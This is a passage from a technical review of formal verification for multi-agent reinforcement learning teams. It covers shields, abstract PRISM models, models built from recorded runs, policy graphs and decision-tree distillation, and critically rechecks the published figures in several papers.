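| Cameras catch agent 3 | < 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| All agents reach the goal | ≥ 0.8 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0 |
| Agent 1 reaches the goal | ≥ 0.85 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.919 | 0.706 |
| Agent 2 reaches the goal | ≥ 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0 |
| Agent 3 reaches the goal | ≥ 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.855 | 0.917 |
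| Expected team reward | ≥ 7 | 7.80 | 7.70 | 7.55 | 5.33 |

The plain agents stayed within all the capture limits, but agent 2 never reached the goal. The paper attributes the low capture rates mainly to the agents not trying to collect all the flags, the same weakness seen in drones that avoid collisions by never moving.

Agent 2's capture probability is 0.297 in the abstract model and 0.118 after training. The paper doesn't print the plan, but we can partly reconstruct it from the published probabilities. In the optimistic model, agent 2 reaches the goal with probability 0.8835, which equals $0.95 \times 0.93$ to four decimal places. This fits a route with two hidden-edge crossings, one with a capture probability of 0.05 and the other 0.07. The probability that all three agents arrive, 0.8393, is the same product multiplied by another 0.95, which fits one crossing by agent 3. On this reading,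 an agent 2 that always used the hidden edge would have a capture probability of $1 - 0.8835 = 0.1165$, very close to the trained agent's 0.118. So the drop from 0.297 probably means that the agents learned to cross at the hidden edge, which is deliberately not assumed in the pessimistic model.

The figure of 0.297 is harder to explain. The same two crossings in full view would give $1 - 0.85 \times 0.79 \approx 0.329$, which is over the limit. Either agent 2's route is more complicated than it appears from the other figures, or the calculation contains an error. The only plan that passed did so by 0.003, so its worst-case pass deserves some caution.

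Without the shield, the agents reached a state outside the plan in 61% of training episodes. Many of these departures may have been harmless. Frequent departures are also unsurprising, because training begins with entirely random actions and gradually reduces their share to 10%.

In a separate test with agents that acted purely at random, the cameras caught agent 1 in 49% of runs without the shield and in none with it. The shield also cut the rate from 46% to 10% for agent 2 and from 52% to 7% for agent 3. It therefore made exploration much safer. It mattered less for the final result, because the team trained without it also met all nine requirements.

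### After the shield is switched off

At test time the shield is off, and the networks act on their own. The stated reason is that the agents have learned which actions the shield would block. Nothing enforces the plan then, and the evidence that the team meets the requirements comes from 10,000 evaluation runs of each policy.

This evidence is strong for the stated limits. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of 0.118 has a 95% margin of about ±0.006, so it is far from the limit of 0.3. If agent 1 is never captured in 10,000 runs, the policy's true capture rate is probably below 0.03%. But a developer could get these simulation results without any abstract model, and they hold only for the simulated building.

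The averages also hide a failure to follow the plan. In the abstract model, agent 3 reaches the goal with probability 0.942, and all three agents reach it with probability 0.839. The difference, 0.103, is the probability that agent 3 arrives but a teammate doesn't. Agent 1 always arrives under the plan, so the missing teammate must be agent 2, which fails with probability 0.1165. So when agent 2 fails, agent 3 should still reach the goal in about 88% of cases (0.103/0.1165).

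For the trained team, the corresponding difference is only 0.036, while agent 2 failed to arrive in 12.7% of runs. Agent 3 therefore reached the goal in at most 28% of the runs in which a teammate failed. In about 7% of all runs, agent 3 neither reached the goal nor was caught, presumably because it used up its 1,000 steps.

El Mqirmi and colleagues plausibly attribute the small shortfall in their results to captures being too rare in training for the remaining agents to learn what the plan required of them afterwards. Agent 3 still meets its requirement of 0.8 because a teammate is seldom missing. In a rescue mission, what the remaining robots do after losing one might be the main concern. Keeping the shield on might not help much, since it can block wrong moves without supplying the right one.

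### The transition model that refinement needs

The refinement algorithm takes the complete Markov game as input. To decide whether a cell can reproduce a crossing, it needs the transition probabilities of every action in every state of the group. But the paper presents the method as one for agents in an unknown environment, and says that building the abstract game requires little expert knowledge beyond the room layout and the upper and lower detection probabilities.

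A modeller who has only the layout and the camera ranges can write a reasonable abstract game but can't run the algorithm, and so must assume the bisimulation that the theorem requires. With the full transition model, the modeller can use the algorithm to establish the bisimulation, but the environment is then a known game, and learning is just a way of computing good policies for it.

The size of the game is a further obstacle. The method avoids model checking the large game, but a full refinement would have to work through that game first. With four moves per agent, the team has 64 joint moves in each state, which makes about 52 billion combinations of state and joint move. The refinement would also have to consider the options that could reproduce them. The paper reports neither the running time of the refinement nor the size of the resulting abstract game, and lists a more efficient implementation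 as future work.

### Abstract models written by experts

The task and the idea of checking a plan before learning come from a single-agent study by Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*. Their game has 14,976 states, and the abstract model they built by hand has 448. Of about $4 \times 10^{99}$ possible plans, they generated 10,000 at random, and 14 met the requirements of reaching the goal with probability at least 0.75 and collecting more than two flags on average. Policies trained on three of the 14 matched the plans' predicted probabilities of reaching the goal (0.90, 0.81 and 0.78) after 100,000 episodes. Ordinary learning reached only 0.72 after 20 million episodes.

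Mason and colleagues use the hidden-edge probabilities for every check, and state that a policy which hasn't learned the best crossings may violate the safety requirements. For example, their safest plan's success probability of 0.90 is consistent with two crossings that each fail with probability 0.05. In full view, the same two crossings would succeed with probability $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$, below the required 0.75. The pessimistic model of El Mqirmi and colleagues addresses this weakness.

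*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to teams and also relies on an expert's abstract model. Two robots have to visit each of six rooms in a nuclear plant three times without running down their batteries. One room is highly radioactive, and each visit carries a damage risk of 0.03 to 0.07, depending on which doors the robot uses. The abstract model records the robots' rooms and the number of visits, and assumes the worst-case battery use for each route. PRISM computes a plan that keeps the total risk at or below 0.20 and meets the other limits. The method then prevents the robots from taking any action that would break the plan.

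The total is a conservative estimate because adding the separate risks slightly overstates the danger. Three visits at 0.04 each add up to 0.12, while the probability of at least one damaging event is about 0.115 if the visits are independent.

In 200 training episodes, the restricted robots never exceeded the accepted risk. The unrestricted pair ended with a policy that had the lowest possible total risk, 0.09, but broke the battery requirement.

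Riley and colleagues prove that the plan meets the requirements in the abstract model, and they note that this guarantee may fail if the model leaves out something important. They do not prove a theorem linking the abstract model to the detailed task. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove one, but it applies only once the bisimulation has been established, which requires the full transition model. If a developer has only a floor plan and rough risk figures, both methods depend on the expert's judgement.

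The methods also differ in whether the plan's restrictions still apply after training. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) keeps them in force, so the final policy can't take an action that the plan excludes. One test in this thesis used three deep-learning agents in a building with nine rooms and a flag in each. The team had to collect at least six flags and keep its total detection risk below 0.30. PRISM found a plan for collecting seven. In five training runs, the team learned to collect all seven, and the risk stayed below the limit throughout, although it varied widely from episode to episode.

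Three agents was also the largest team Riley tried, and the thesis doesn't establish how many more the model checker could handle. The tools had trouble optimising a plan for more than two objectives at once.

The thesis also deals with abstract models that turn out to be wrong. In one extension, agents that discover a new room or a changed connection update the abstract model while learning. The model checker then computes a new plan, and in the meantime the agents follow backup restrictions based on the parts of the old model that still seem correct. This works only if the agents' sensors can recognise a new danger. In the flag-collection building, they would have to notice a camera that isn't in the model before it catches them.

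## Building a model from recorded runs: search-and-rescue teams

COOL-MC requires the rules of the game in the PRISM language, and the refinement algorithm of El Mqirmi and colleagues requires every transition probability. But a developer may have only a simulator in which the trained team can run. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) build a model from such runs. They record what the team does, merge similar states, and use the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. They did this to explain a team's behaviour to its users, and added a model checker a year later.

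### From recorded moves to 63 states

In the main example, a drone and two ground robots work on a grid. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground robot, removing an obstacle takes both ground robots, and any robot can put out the fire. The user chooses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a robot's state. This example uses six, two for each task, such as "victim detected" and "victim rescued". Six predicates for each of three robots make 18 bits, so there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, conceivable abstract states.

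Each recorded move consists of a detailed state, a joint action and the next detailed state. The program replaces both detailed states with their bit patterns and adds one to the count for that abstract transition. If the drone flies up to the victim, for example, its "victim detected" bit changes from 0 to 1. No bit changes when all three robots cross empty floor, so that move counts as a loop. After counting all the moves, the program turns the counts into probabilities. The recordings in this example produced a model with 63 states and 577 transitions.

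| Task | Robots | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | 5,048 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | 4,985 |
| Warehouse deliveries | 4 | 16 | 387 |
| Warehouse deliveries | 19 | 114 | 1,500 |
| Food collection | 9 | 482 | 5,841 |

The probabilities in this model describe the outcomes of each joint action but not how often the team chooses that action, so the model is not yet an induced Markov chain. Suppose the robots wait in 2 of 100 visits to a state, and waiting always leads to a collision. The model assigns a probability of 1 to this transition, while the induced chain would assign 0.02. A developer who wants to check $P_{\le 0.01}(\mathrm{F}\ \textit{collision})$ therefore has to multiply the model's probabilities by the action frequencies first.

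The same gap affects the summaries that Boggess and colleagues show to users. To find the most probable path from the start to the completed mission, they give each transition the length $-\log T$, where $T$ is its probability, and run a standard shortest-path algorithm. As described, the method can select a path through a joint action that the team hardly ever takes. For the three robots, the path has eight states, and the program condenses it into a chart showing that the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire.

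### Answering questions about single decisions

Users can also ask when the robots do something, why they don't do it in a given state, or what they do under given conditions. For a "when" question, the program sorts the abstract states into those where the action occurs and those where it doesn't. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm then finds a short logical formula that separates the two groups, and a template turns the formula into a sentence.

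Applied directly to a team, this method gives odd answers. One is that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire. Boggess and colleagues therefore restrict the formula to relevant robots and predicates. The filtered version answered every query in under four seconds, while the unfiltered one exceeded the one-hour limit on "when" and "why not" queries for the larger teams. But the filter relies on the user's knowledge of which robots a task needs, so an answer that a ground robot must help comes partly from the user and not only from the recordings.

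In a study, 116 participants each answered questions using both the new and the comparison material. On average, they got 1.8 of 2 questions right with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. They got 5.2 of 6 right with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. The significance tests seem to treat every answer as an independent observation, because the test for the charts has 462 degrees of freedom, while a paired test on 116 people would have 115. The differences are large enough that this hardly matters.

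### Could the team follow another plan?

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let the user propose a different order of tasks and ask why the team doesn't follow it. The abstract state now records which tasks each robot has completed. If $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ stand for "these robots complete this task", the query becomes

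$$P_{>0}\big(\mathrm{F}(\tau_1 \wedge \mathrm{F}(\tau_2 \wedge \mathrm{F}\,\tau_3))\big).$$

The formula belongs to PCTL*, an extension of PCTL in which temporal operators can be nested like this. PRISM searches the model for a path that completes the three tasks in this order, possibly with other tasks in between. If it finds one, the program reports that the plan is feasible. The missing action frequencies don't affect this result because the query only tests whether the probability is above zero.

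If PRISM finds no path, the recordings may simply have been too short, as Boggess and colleagues acknowledge. The program then collects more runs where they are most likely to help:

1. It unfolds the model into a tree of paths and scores each node by how many steps of the user's plan the path has completed. It abandons a branch that contradicts the plan.
2. It picks the node with the highest score. Among equals, it prefers the one with the fewest recorded samples.
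3. It takes a detailed state recorded for that node, restarts the simulator there, and lets the trained team run.
4. It adds the new moves to the model and continues with the next node. After the last rollout, PRISM checks the query again.

The experiments used a small search of 10 rollouts, each at most 50 steps long. Even if all ten started from the right place and the sought behaviour occurred in a quarter of such rollouts, the chance of missing it in all ten would be $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. The additional runs also over-represent the states that interest the user, so the updated counts give poor estimates of how often something happens in ordinary operation.

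When the second check fails too, the program explains the failure and repairs the plan one step at a time. In the worked example, the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robot I to rescue the victim alone, and then robots II and III to fight the fire. No recorded path begins with the obstacle. The program collects the states in which robots I and II have just removed it and uses Quine–McCluskey to find that the fire was already out in all of them. It explains that the robots must fight the fire first, moves the firefighting to the front of the plan, and checks again. The rescue then fails because robot I has only rescued the victim together with robot III. The program adds robot III to the rescue, PRISM finds a path, and the program stops.

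In the recordings, the fire was always out before the robots removed the obstacle, but that isn't enough to justify the word "must." The flames may block the way, or the robots may just have happened to learn that order in training. Counting transitions can't distinguish between these explanations, so a user can't learn from the counts whether retraining could produce the other order.

The method ran on four tasks with up to nine agents. Feasible queries took between 0.8 and 24.4 seconds, and infeasible ones took between 2.2 and 126.8 seconds. The largest model, for four warehouse robots with eight tasks, had 1,089 states. Adding agents could shrink the model, which had 211 states for four food collectors but 152 for five, because the larger team repeated the same trajectories more often.

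In a second user study, 88 participants read an explanation of why one plan fails and then judged whether another plan was feasible. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with an adapted single-agent method. The comparison favored the new explanations because the older method reports only the first failure in a plan, and Boggess and colleagues note that their sample question can't be answered without the second. Participants also rated the new explanations higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness for answering the questions, but not significantly higher for completeness, reliability or trust. Both user studies measure how well people can use an explanation, and neither paper reports comparing the model's probabilities with new runs of the team.

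### "Sound" and the events that nobody recorded

Boggess and colleagues call their abstraction sound because every transition with a probability above zero matches at least one move that the team made. In verification, "sound" usually means the reverse, that the model includes every move the system can make. An abstraction of that kind is called conservative, and if it contains no collision, the system has none. A sampled model covers only what the team did in the recorded runs, so it is good evidence that the team can make a certain move but much weaker evidence that the team never makes a move missing from the model.

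How much weaker depends on the number of observations. That 300 clean runs are still compatible with a collision rate of 1% follows from a short calculation. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The same calculation applies to visits to a single state. At 95% confidence, $n$ visits without a collision rule out only collision probabilities above about $3/n$, so ruling out probabilities above 0.1% takes about 3,000 collision-free visits.

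States often receive far fewer than 300 visits. Boggess and colleagues evaluated each team for at most 10,000 steps. If a step is one joint move, states in the three-robot model were visited about 159 times on average, and states in the five-robot model about 12 times. The five-robot team made each of its 4,985 recorded transitions only twice on average. At the same confidence level, 12 visits without seeing an event cannot rule out that it happens 22% of the time. Visits within one run also tend to be similar, so the effective number is even smaller.

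A later study suggests how much behaviour a sample of runs can miss. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) study teams in which each robot acts on its own local view, which they say their earlier work did not handle. For each run, they draw a diagram showing which robots completed which tasks and which tasks had to come before others. For a nine-robot search-and-rescue team with seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

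If all possible diagrams were equally likely, there would have to be at least about 1,650 of them for 100 runs to have even a 5% chance of producing no repeats. With that many, the next run would have about a 94% chance of producing a new diagram. The diagrams had only six different arrow counts, so many of them probably look alike. But these 100 runs are very little evidence that the team never uses a certain order of tasks.

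The explanations in this study distinguish conditions that "must" hold from ones that "may" be needed. In the warehouse task with 19 deliveries, all 153 conditions found for one type of question were "may" conditions. The distinction accounts for uncertainty about the order of tasks within a recorded run, which arises because the robots share no clock, but not for runs that weren't recorded.

### A path nobody took

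Merging states causes a different error, which more recordings can't remove. In an invented example, a robot carries supplies from a base through a corridor to a ward and returns empty. It never turns around in the corridor. The predicates record only where the robot is, so the model has three states. After many trips, the frequencies are as follows.

| From | to base | to corridor | to ward |
|---|---|---|---|
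| base | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| corridor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot leaves the corridor for the ward on half of its crossings and for the base on the other half. In the model, a robot that has just left the base therefore has a 0.5 probability of going straight back without delivering anything, whereas the real robot always reaches the ward in two steps. The model is still sound in Boggess and colleagues' sense, because each transition in the false path base–corridor–base occurred hundreds of times. Recording more trips would only bring the corridor's probabilities closer to 0.5.

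For the same reason, the answer "feasible" in the 2023 method can be wrong. In their proof that this answer is always right, Boggess and colleagues infer that the team can carry out the whole path because every transition on it matches a recorded move. As in the corridor example, that doesn't follow. Their abstract states record which tasks are done but not in what order. Suppose the team sometimes fights the fire before removing the obstacle and sometimes after, and goes on to rescue the victim only if it fought the fire first. If the same robots did the same tasks, both histories end in the same abstract state. The model then contains the path obstacle, fire, victim, and the program would report that plan as feasible even though the team never completes the tasks in that order.

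A sampled model with merged states can thus contain paths that the team never takes and lack others that it does take, so a pass or a fail in the model may not hold for the team. If the model shows that a plan is feasible, the developer can confirm this by searching the recordings for one run that follows the whole plan. Such a run proves the plan feasible without any model. But relying on single runs gives up the main benefit of the model, its ability to combine pieces of different runs. If two independent faults each occur in 5% of runs, 100 recordings will probably include each fault but no run with both. The developer can still use a model to estimate that both occur together in 0.25% of runs.

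Adding a fourth predicate, "carrying supplies", fixes the corridor problem. It splits the corridor into two states, and every probability becomes 1. When nobody knows which predicate is missing, each state can include earlier observations instead. Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, give an example with two merged regions in which the simple frequency model produces sequences that the original system can't. Their abstract states consist of the last few observations, and they lengthen this memory until successive models hardly differ. In the corridor, one earlier place is enough, because "base, corridor" always leads to the ward.

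They prove that the method converges for a class of deterministic systems, assuming that the transition probabilities are known exactly. When the number of recordings is limited, a longer memory leaves fewer visits per state on average. Adding one previous state of memory to the 63-state model could produce up to 577 states and reduce the average number of visits per state from 159 to as few as 17.

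In *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022) address behaviour missing from the recorded runs. They sample whole trajectories from independent random starting points and use short sequences of observations as abstract states. They then bound, at a chosen confidence level, the probability that a new trajectory shows behaviour missing from the model. A passing result on a sampled model needs this kind of statistical support. The method applies to systems in which only the starting point is random, so it could fit a team with deterministic policies in a deterministic simulator, but not robots that choose their actions at random.

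### Policy graphs and the surrogate test

A policy graph is a closely related model. Its nodes are again combinations of predicate values, and each edge is labelled with an action and a frequency. Here the frequency covers both the agent's choice and the outcome, so the frequencies on the edges leaving a node add up to 1, and the graph can serve directly as an estimated Markov chain. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domenech i Vila and colleagues, 2024) uses such graphs to explain agents in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The paper also tests the graphs by turning each one into a new agent and comparing its score with the original agent's.

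This surrogate agent looks up the current predicate values in the graph and picks one of the actions recorded for them. If the graph doesn't contain that combination of values, the agent uses a recorded state that differs in one predicate, or acts at random if there is none. The researchers built the graphs from 1,500 episodes for each of five kitchen layouts and ran the surrogates in 500 more. They compared a greedy surrogate, which always takes the most frequent action, with a stochastic one, which draws actions according to their frequencies.

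The stochastic surrogates followed the originals more consistently than the greedy ones did. In one layout where the cooks can block each other, the stochastic surrogates scored almost as well as the originals, while the greedy ones failed to function. In two easier layouts, the greedy surrogates scored higher than the originals. For a safety check, scoring higher is also a failure of imitation, and it carries the same risk as when COOL-MC replaces a stochastic policy with its most likely action.

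The choice of predicates mattered most where the agents depend on each other. In a layout that neither cook can complete alone, the surrogates needed a predicate for the partner's position to perform well. In most other layouts, they performed well without any information about the partner.

The graphs were incomplete even after 1,500 episodes. The ten predicates allow about 37 million combinations, and the largest graph contained 8,566 of them. During its 500 test episodes, the stochastic surrogate for that graph reached 1,260 combinations that the graph lacked, although it spent only 3.2% of its steps in them. The original agent may never enter some of these states, since slightly different choices lead the surrogate to different states.

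A surrogate can also score about as well as the original policy while behaving differently. In an earlier single-agent experiment that Domenech i Vila and colleagues summarise, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The original succeeded in 78.65% of runs and its surrogate in 78.16%, but the correlation between their average cart movements was only 0.26. The similar success rates would therefore be little evidence that the two agents were equally good at keeping the cart away from the edge of the track. A developer who wants to check collisions on a policy graph should compare the collision rates of the surrogate and the original, not just their rewards.

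*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) develops measures of how reliable and how understandable such a graph is. Reliability and understandability tend to conflict, because a graph with few predicates is easier to read but treats more situations as the same. The researchers also point out that an agent's choice may depend on earlier states as well as the current one.

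*BARD-MARL* (2026) uses policy graphs to look for faulty agents in a trained traffic-control team. It clusters each agent's observations automatically, so nobody has to write predicates, and each node in the graph is a pair of a cluster and an action. It then computes features of each agent's graph, such as the number of nodes and how unpredictable the transitions are, and combines them with data on how the agents communicate. The recordings can be less complete than those needed for a safety check, because an incomplete graph can still help to expose a faulty agent, as long as the fault changes the recorded behaviour.

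## Replacing neural networks with decision trees: communicating drones

A decision tree assigns an action to every situation, including those that never came up in the recordings, for which a policy graph has no entry. In June 2026, Farooq and Iqbal trained decision trees to copy the networks of a drone team, translated the trees into PRISM and checked 18 properties. The networks still steer the drones, so the results are useful only to the extent that they also hold for the networks.

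### Trees that copy networks

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) trained small networks to imitate large game-playing ones, and researchers still call the technique policy distillation. The simplest version is to run the original policy, record what it does in each situation, and fit the copy to the records.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can go wrong. The training data contain only situations that the original reaches. After one mistake, the copy may reach situations that the original never does, and make further mistakes there. If its error rate on the recorded situations is $\varepsilon$, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ steps can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. Their method, DAgger, runs the copy, labels the situations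 it reaches with the original's actions, adds them to the data and fits the copy again.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, samples training situations in proportion to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward the network can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if it takes action $a$ first. The weight is large where the worst action would be costly, as for a robot at a doorway, and small in an empty corridor. This makes the trees much smaller. For perfect play in the video game *Pong*, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger 7,967.

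A decision tree with 31 nodes played a simplified *Pong* perfectly in simulation, but a logic solver found a case near the edge of the screen in which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network didn't have this fault. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The repaired tree replaces the network, so the proof applies to the policy in use.

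A team of agents needs decision trees that produce coordinated behavior. In one game from *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), two defenders have to cover two targets. When the defenders' trees learned separately, both defenders concentrated on the same target. The MAVIPER algorithm grows the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the teammates' finished trees will do. Its defenders usually divided the targets between them. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) later cut the training time for a three-agent navigation task from about 21,200 seconds to 206, with nearly the same performance.

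These trees, too, are meant to replace the networks, which can reduce performance. In the navigation task, the team's penalty was about 144 with either algorithm's trees and 123 with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal avoid this loss by keeping the networks.

### Five drones, three targets and 128 messages

The drones move on a 20 by 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell. It can detect a target only within a distance of two but can exchange messages with any drone within a distance of eight.

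Each message is a whole number from 1 to 128. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes how networks learn to send such numbers. Part of the network turns the agent's observation into a vector, a list of numbers. The program compares this vector with a codebook of learned vectors and transmits only the position of the closest match, which takes seven bits for a codebook with 128 entries. During training, a penalty called an information bottleneck discourages details that don't help to predict the reward. In the drone study, the receiver combines the vectors that all incoming messages stand for, giving some more weight than others.

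The networks in the bandwidth paper had a codebook of size 16 and succeeded in 38.8% of runs, compared with 13.8% for agents without messages. The verification study used a different team of drones, which had a reported success rate of 73.8%.

### From networks to a PRISM model

The verification has four stages:

1. Describe each situation by up to 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target.
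2. Train a decision tree for each drone to predict the network's action from these features.
3. Translate the trees into a PRISM model.
4. Check the properties on small parts of the team, and add up the collision risks of all pairs of drones.

How closely a tree matches the network depends heavily on the features it uses. A tree that uses only the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation picks the same action as the network in 78.2% of test cases. Adding positions and distances raises this to 89.4%, adding information about messages to 94.7%, and adding the state of the task, such as the time left, to 97.9%. The networks also have memory, which the trees replace with short records of recent moves and rewards. Fewer than 5% of the tests inside the trees use these records, so memory seems to matter little in this task.

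Farooq and Iqbal trained the trees on 100,000 recorded decisions and measured fidelity on another 20,000. Each tree has about 1,800 tests, and each decision uses at most 15 of them. They used a standard tree-fitting algorithm without VIPER's weights, and they don't describe letting the trees act to collect new training situations.

To run a tree, the PRISM model has to compute every feature from whole numbers. For example, the test "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The grid makes this easy. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that, for trees controlling continuous systems, no algorithm can decide safety in general, even with the simplest dynamics.

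The model also allows for imperfect copying. If 94% of the test cases that reach a certain end point of the tree have the action given there, the model takes this action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks one of the others at random. This treats the network's departures from the tree as random slips, but many of them are probably systematic. If a network goes forward where its tree waits, it may do so every time the situation comes up. Such a systematic difference can produce a long deadlock or a repeated near miss, which random slips rarely do. Removing the slips from the model lowered the collision probability only from 0.3% to 0.25%, but this doesn't test the effect of systematic errors.

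### Adding up the risk of each pair

Five drones have far too many joint states for a chain of the kind that COOL-MC builds. A collision, however, always involves two drones in the same cell. Farooq and Iqbal therefore compute a collision probability for each pair and add them up:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

This inequality, called the union bound, holds whether or not the collisions are independent. The sum can be too high because a run in which two pairs collide is counted twice. For three drones, PRISM could also check the whole team at once, which gave 0.10%, compared with a sum of 0.12%. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. For seven drones, the sum was 0.41%, compared with 0.38% in simulation.

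The saving here comes from modelling the drones in pairs rather than from replacing the networks with decision trees. A program could in principle query the networks for each state of a pair's model, although the state would have to include the networks' memory.

The other drones affect each pair by sending messages and getting in the way. The model replaces these drones with random processes, whose probabilities come from 1,000 extra runs. It sorts situations into contexts by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance. The paper reports 48 contexts, though 16 regions, four neighbour levels and three distance ranges would make 192. The median context has only 87 observations, so the union bound adds up uncertain estimates of risk, and the true risk could be higher than the bound.

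Farooq and Iqbal try to allow for this. Halving the data behind the random processes changed the collision result by 0.08 percentage points, and they take 0.08 as the largest possible error for each pair. They conclude that even in the worst case, the total for seven drones stays well below the 1% limit. It doesn't:

$$0.41\% + 21 \times 0.08\% = 2.09\%.$$

Even the five-drone team would reach $0.3\% + 10 \times 0.08\% = 1.1\%$.

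This worst case is probably far too pessimistic. The individual risks for seven drones lie between 0.008% and 0.042%, so an error of 0.08 percentage points would exceed all of them. The 0.08 seems to be the change for the whole team, so there is probably no reason to multiply it by the number of pairs. But the change from halving a data set isn't an upper limit on the error, so the argument gives no guarantee with or without the multiplication.

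The sum also becomes less useful as the team grows. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that the risk for ten drones, with 45 pairs at 0.03% each, would total 1.35%. This is too high to pass, though they describe it as approaching the limit. However, the risk per pair fell from 0.04% with three drones to 0.02% with seven, and at 0.02% a team of ten would just pass.

Checking took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five, and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. The published formula for the running time, $3.8 \cdot N^{2.9}$ minutes for $N$ drones, gives 404 minutes for five. Replacing 3.8 with about 0.7 would fit the measurements better. The size of the models is also unclear. The paper reports about 160,000 states for a pair's model, but the positions of two drones alone give $400 \times 399 = 159{,}600$ combinations. The reported figure is therefore too small to include the velocities, messages,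 captured targets and clock that the model should also contain.

### Sixteen properties out of eighteen, or fifteen

The table shows the results for five drones. The last column comes from 10,000 simulated runs using the original networks, with 95% margins in percentage points. A dash means the paper gives no simulated figure.

| Property | Requirement | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | ≤ 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% ± 0.09 |
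| A drone violates the boundary | ≤ 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% ± 0.26 |
| The drones always keep a minimum distance | ≥ 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% ± 0.29 |
| The team gets stuck in a deadlock | ≤ 2% | 0.8% | – |
| The drones always stay connected | ≥ 90% | 94.3% | – |
| They capture at least one target | ≥ 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% ± 0.25 |
| They capture all three within 200 steps | ≥ 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% ± 0.98 |
| They coordinate a capture | ≥ 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% ± 0.68 |
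| They take on different roles | ≥ 75% | 68.8% | – |

Farooq and Iqbal report that 16 of the 18 properties hold, including all five safety properties. The two that fail are that the drones capture all three targets in time and that they take on different roles.

A third property should also count as a failure. It requires the drones to capture at least three targets with probability at least 0.7. It has no explicit deadline, but every run ends after 200 steps and there are only three targets, so it describes the same event as the full-capture property, which has a probability of 43.8%. That leaves 15 of the 18 properties satisfied. One of these, that every run eventually ends, follows from the 200-step limit whatever the drones do. It is also unclear what the 73.8% success rate measures, since the networks capture all three targets in only 48.2% of runs.

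The reported probability that the drones ever lose their connection, 5.7%, doesn't fit the description of the model. The drones are connected if messages can reach every drone, directly or through other drones. According to the paper, they start at uniformly random positions, where two drones are out of range of each other with probability 0.66. The probability that a given drone has all four others out of range is then at least $0.66^4 \approx 0.19$, so at least 19% of runs would begin with an isolated drone. Either the drones start closer together than described, or the check ignores the beginning of the run. Anyone applying the collision figure would have to know which, because that figure holds only for the starting positions in the model.

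The definition of a collision is also narrow. Two drones must be in the same cell at the same step, so neighbours that swap cells don't count as colliding.

### Whole-number and continuous messages

Farooq and Iqbal repeated the procedure for teams trained with CommNet and TarMAC, two older methods in which each message is a vector of 64 numbers. PRISM needs a finite model, so they sorted the vectors into 128 clusters and used the cluster number as the message.

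| Messages | Fidelity | Properties met | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook of 128 | 97.9% | 16 of 18 | 52 min |
| TarMAC | 86.3% | 14 of 18 | 3 h 12 min |
| CommNet | 84.7% | 13 of 18 | 2 h 48 min |

The three teams had similar success rates, between 70% and 74%. Codebook messages therefore made the policies easier to copy and check without an obvious loss of performance. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the lower fidelity of the other teams partly to information lost in the clustering. But trees trained on the original vectors reached only 85.1%, about the same as with clusters. A more likely reason is that each test in a tree uses a single number, which is a clumsy way to divide a 64-dimensional space.

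The lower number of properties met doesn't show that the CommNet and TarMAC teams behave worse. At a fidelity of about 85%, a tree picks a different action from its network roughly once in seven decisions, so some of the failures may occur only in the trees. The paper gives no simulation results that could show whether the networks fail too.

### Why 97.9% fidelity guarantees nothing

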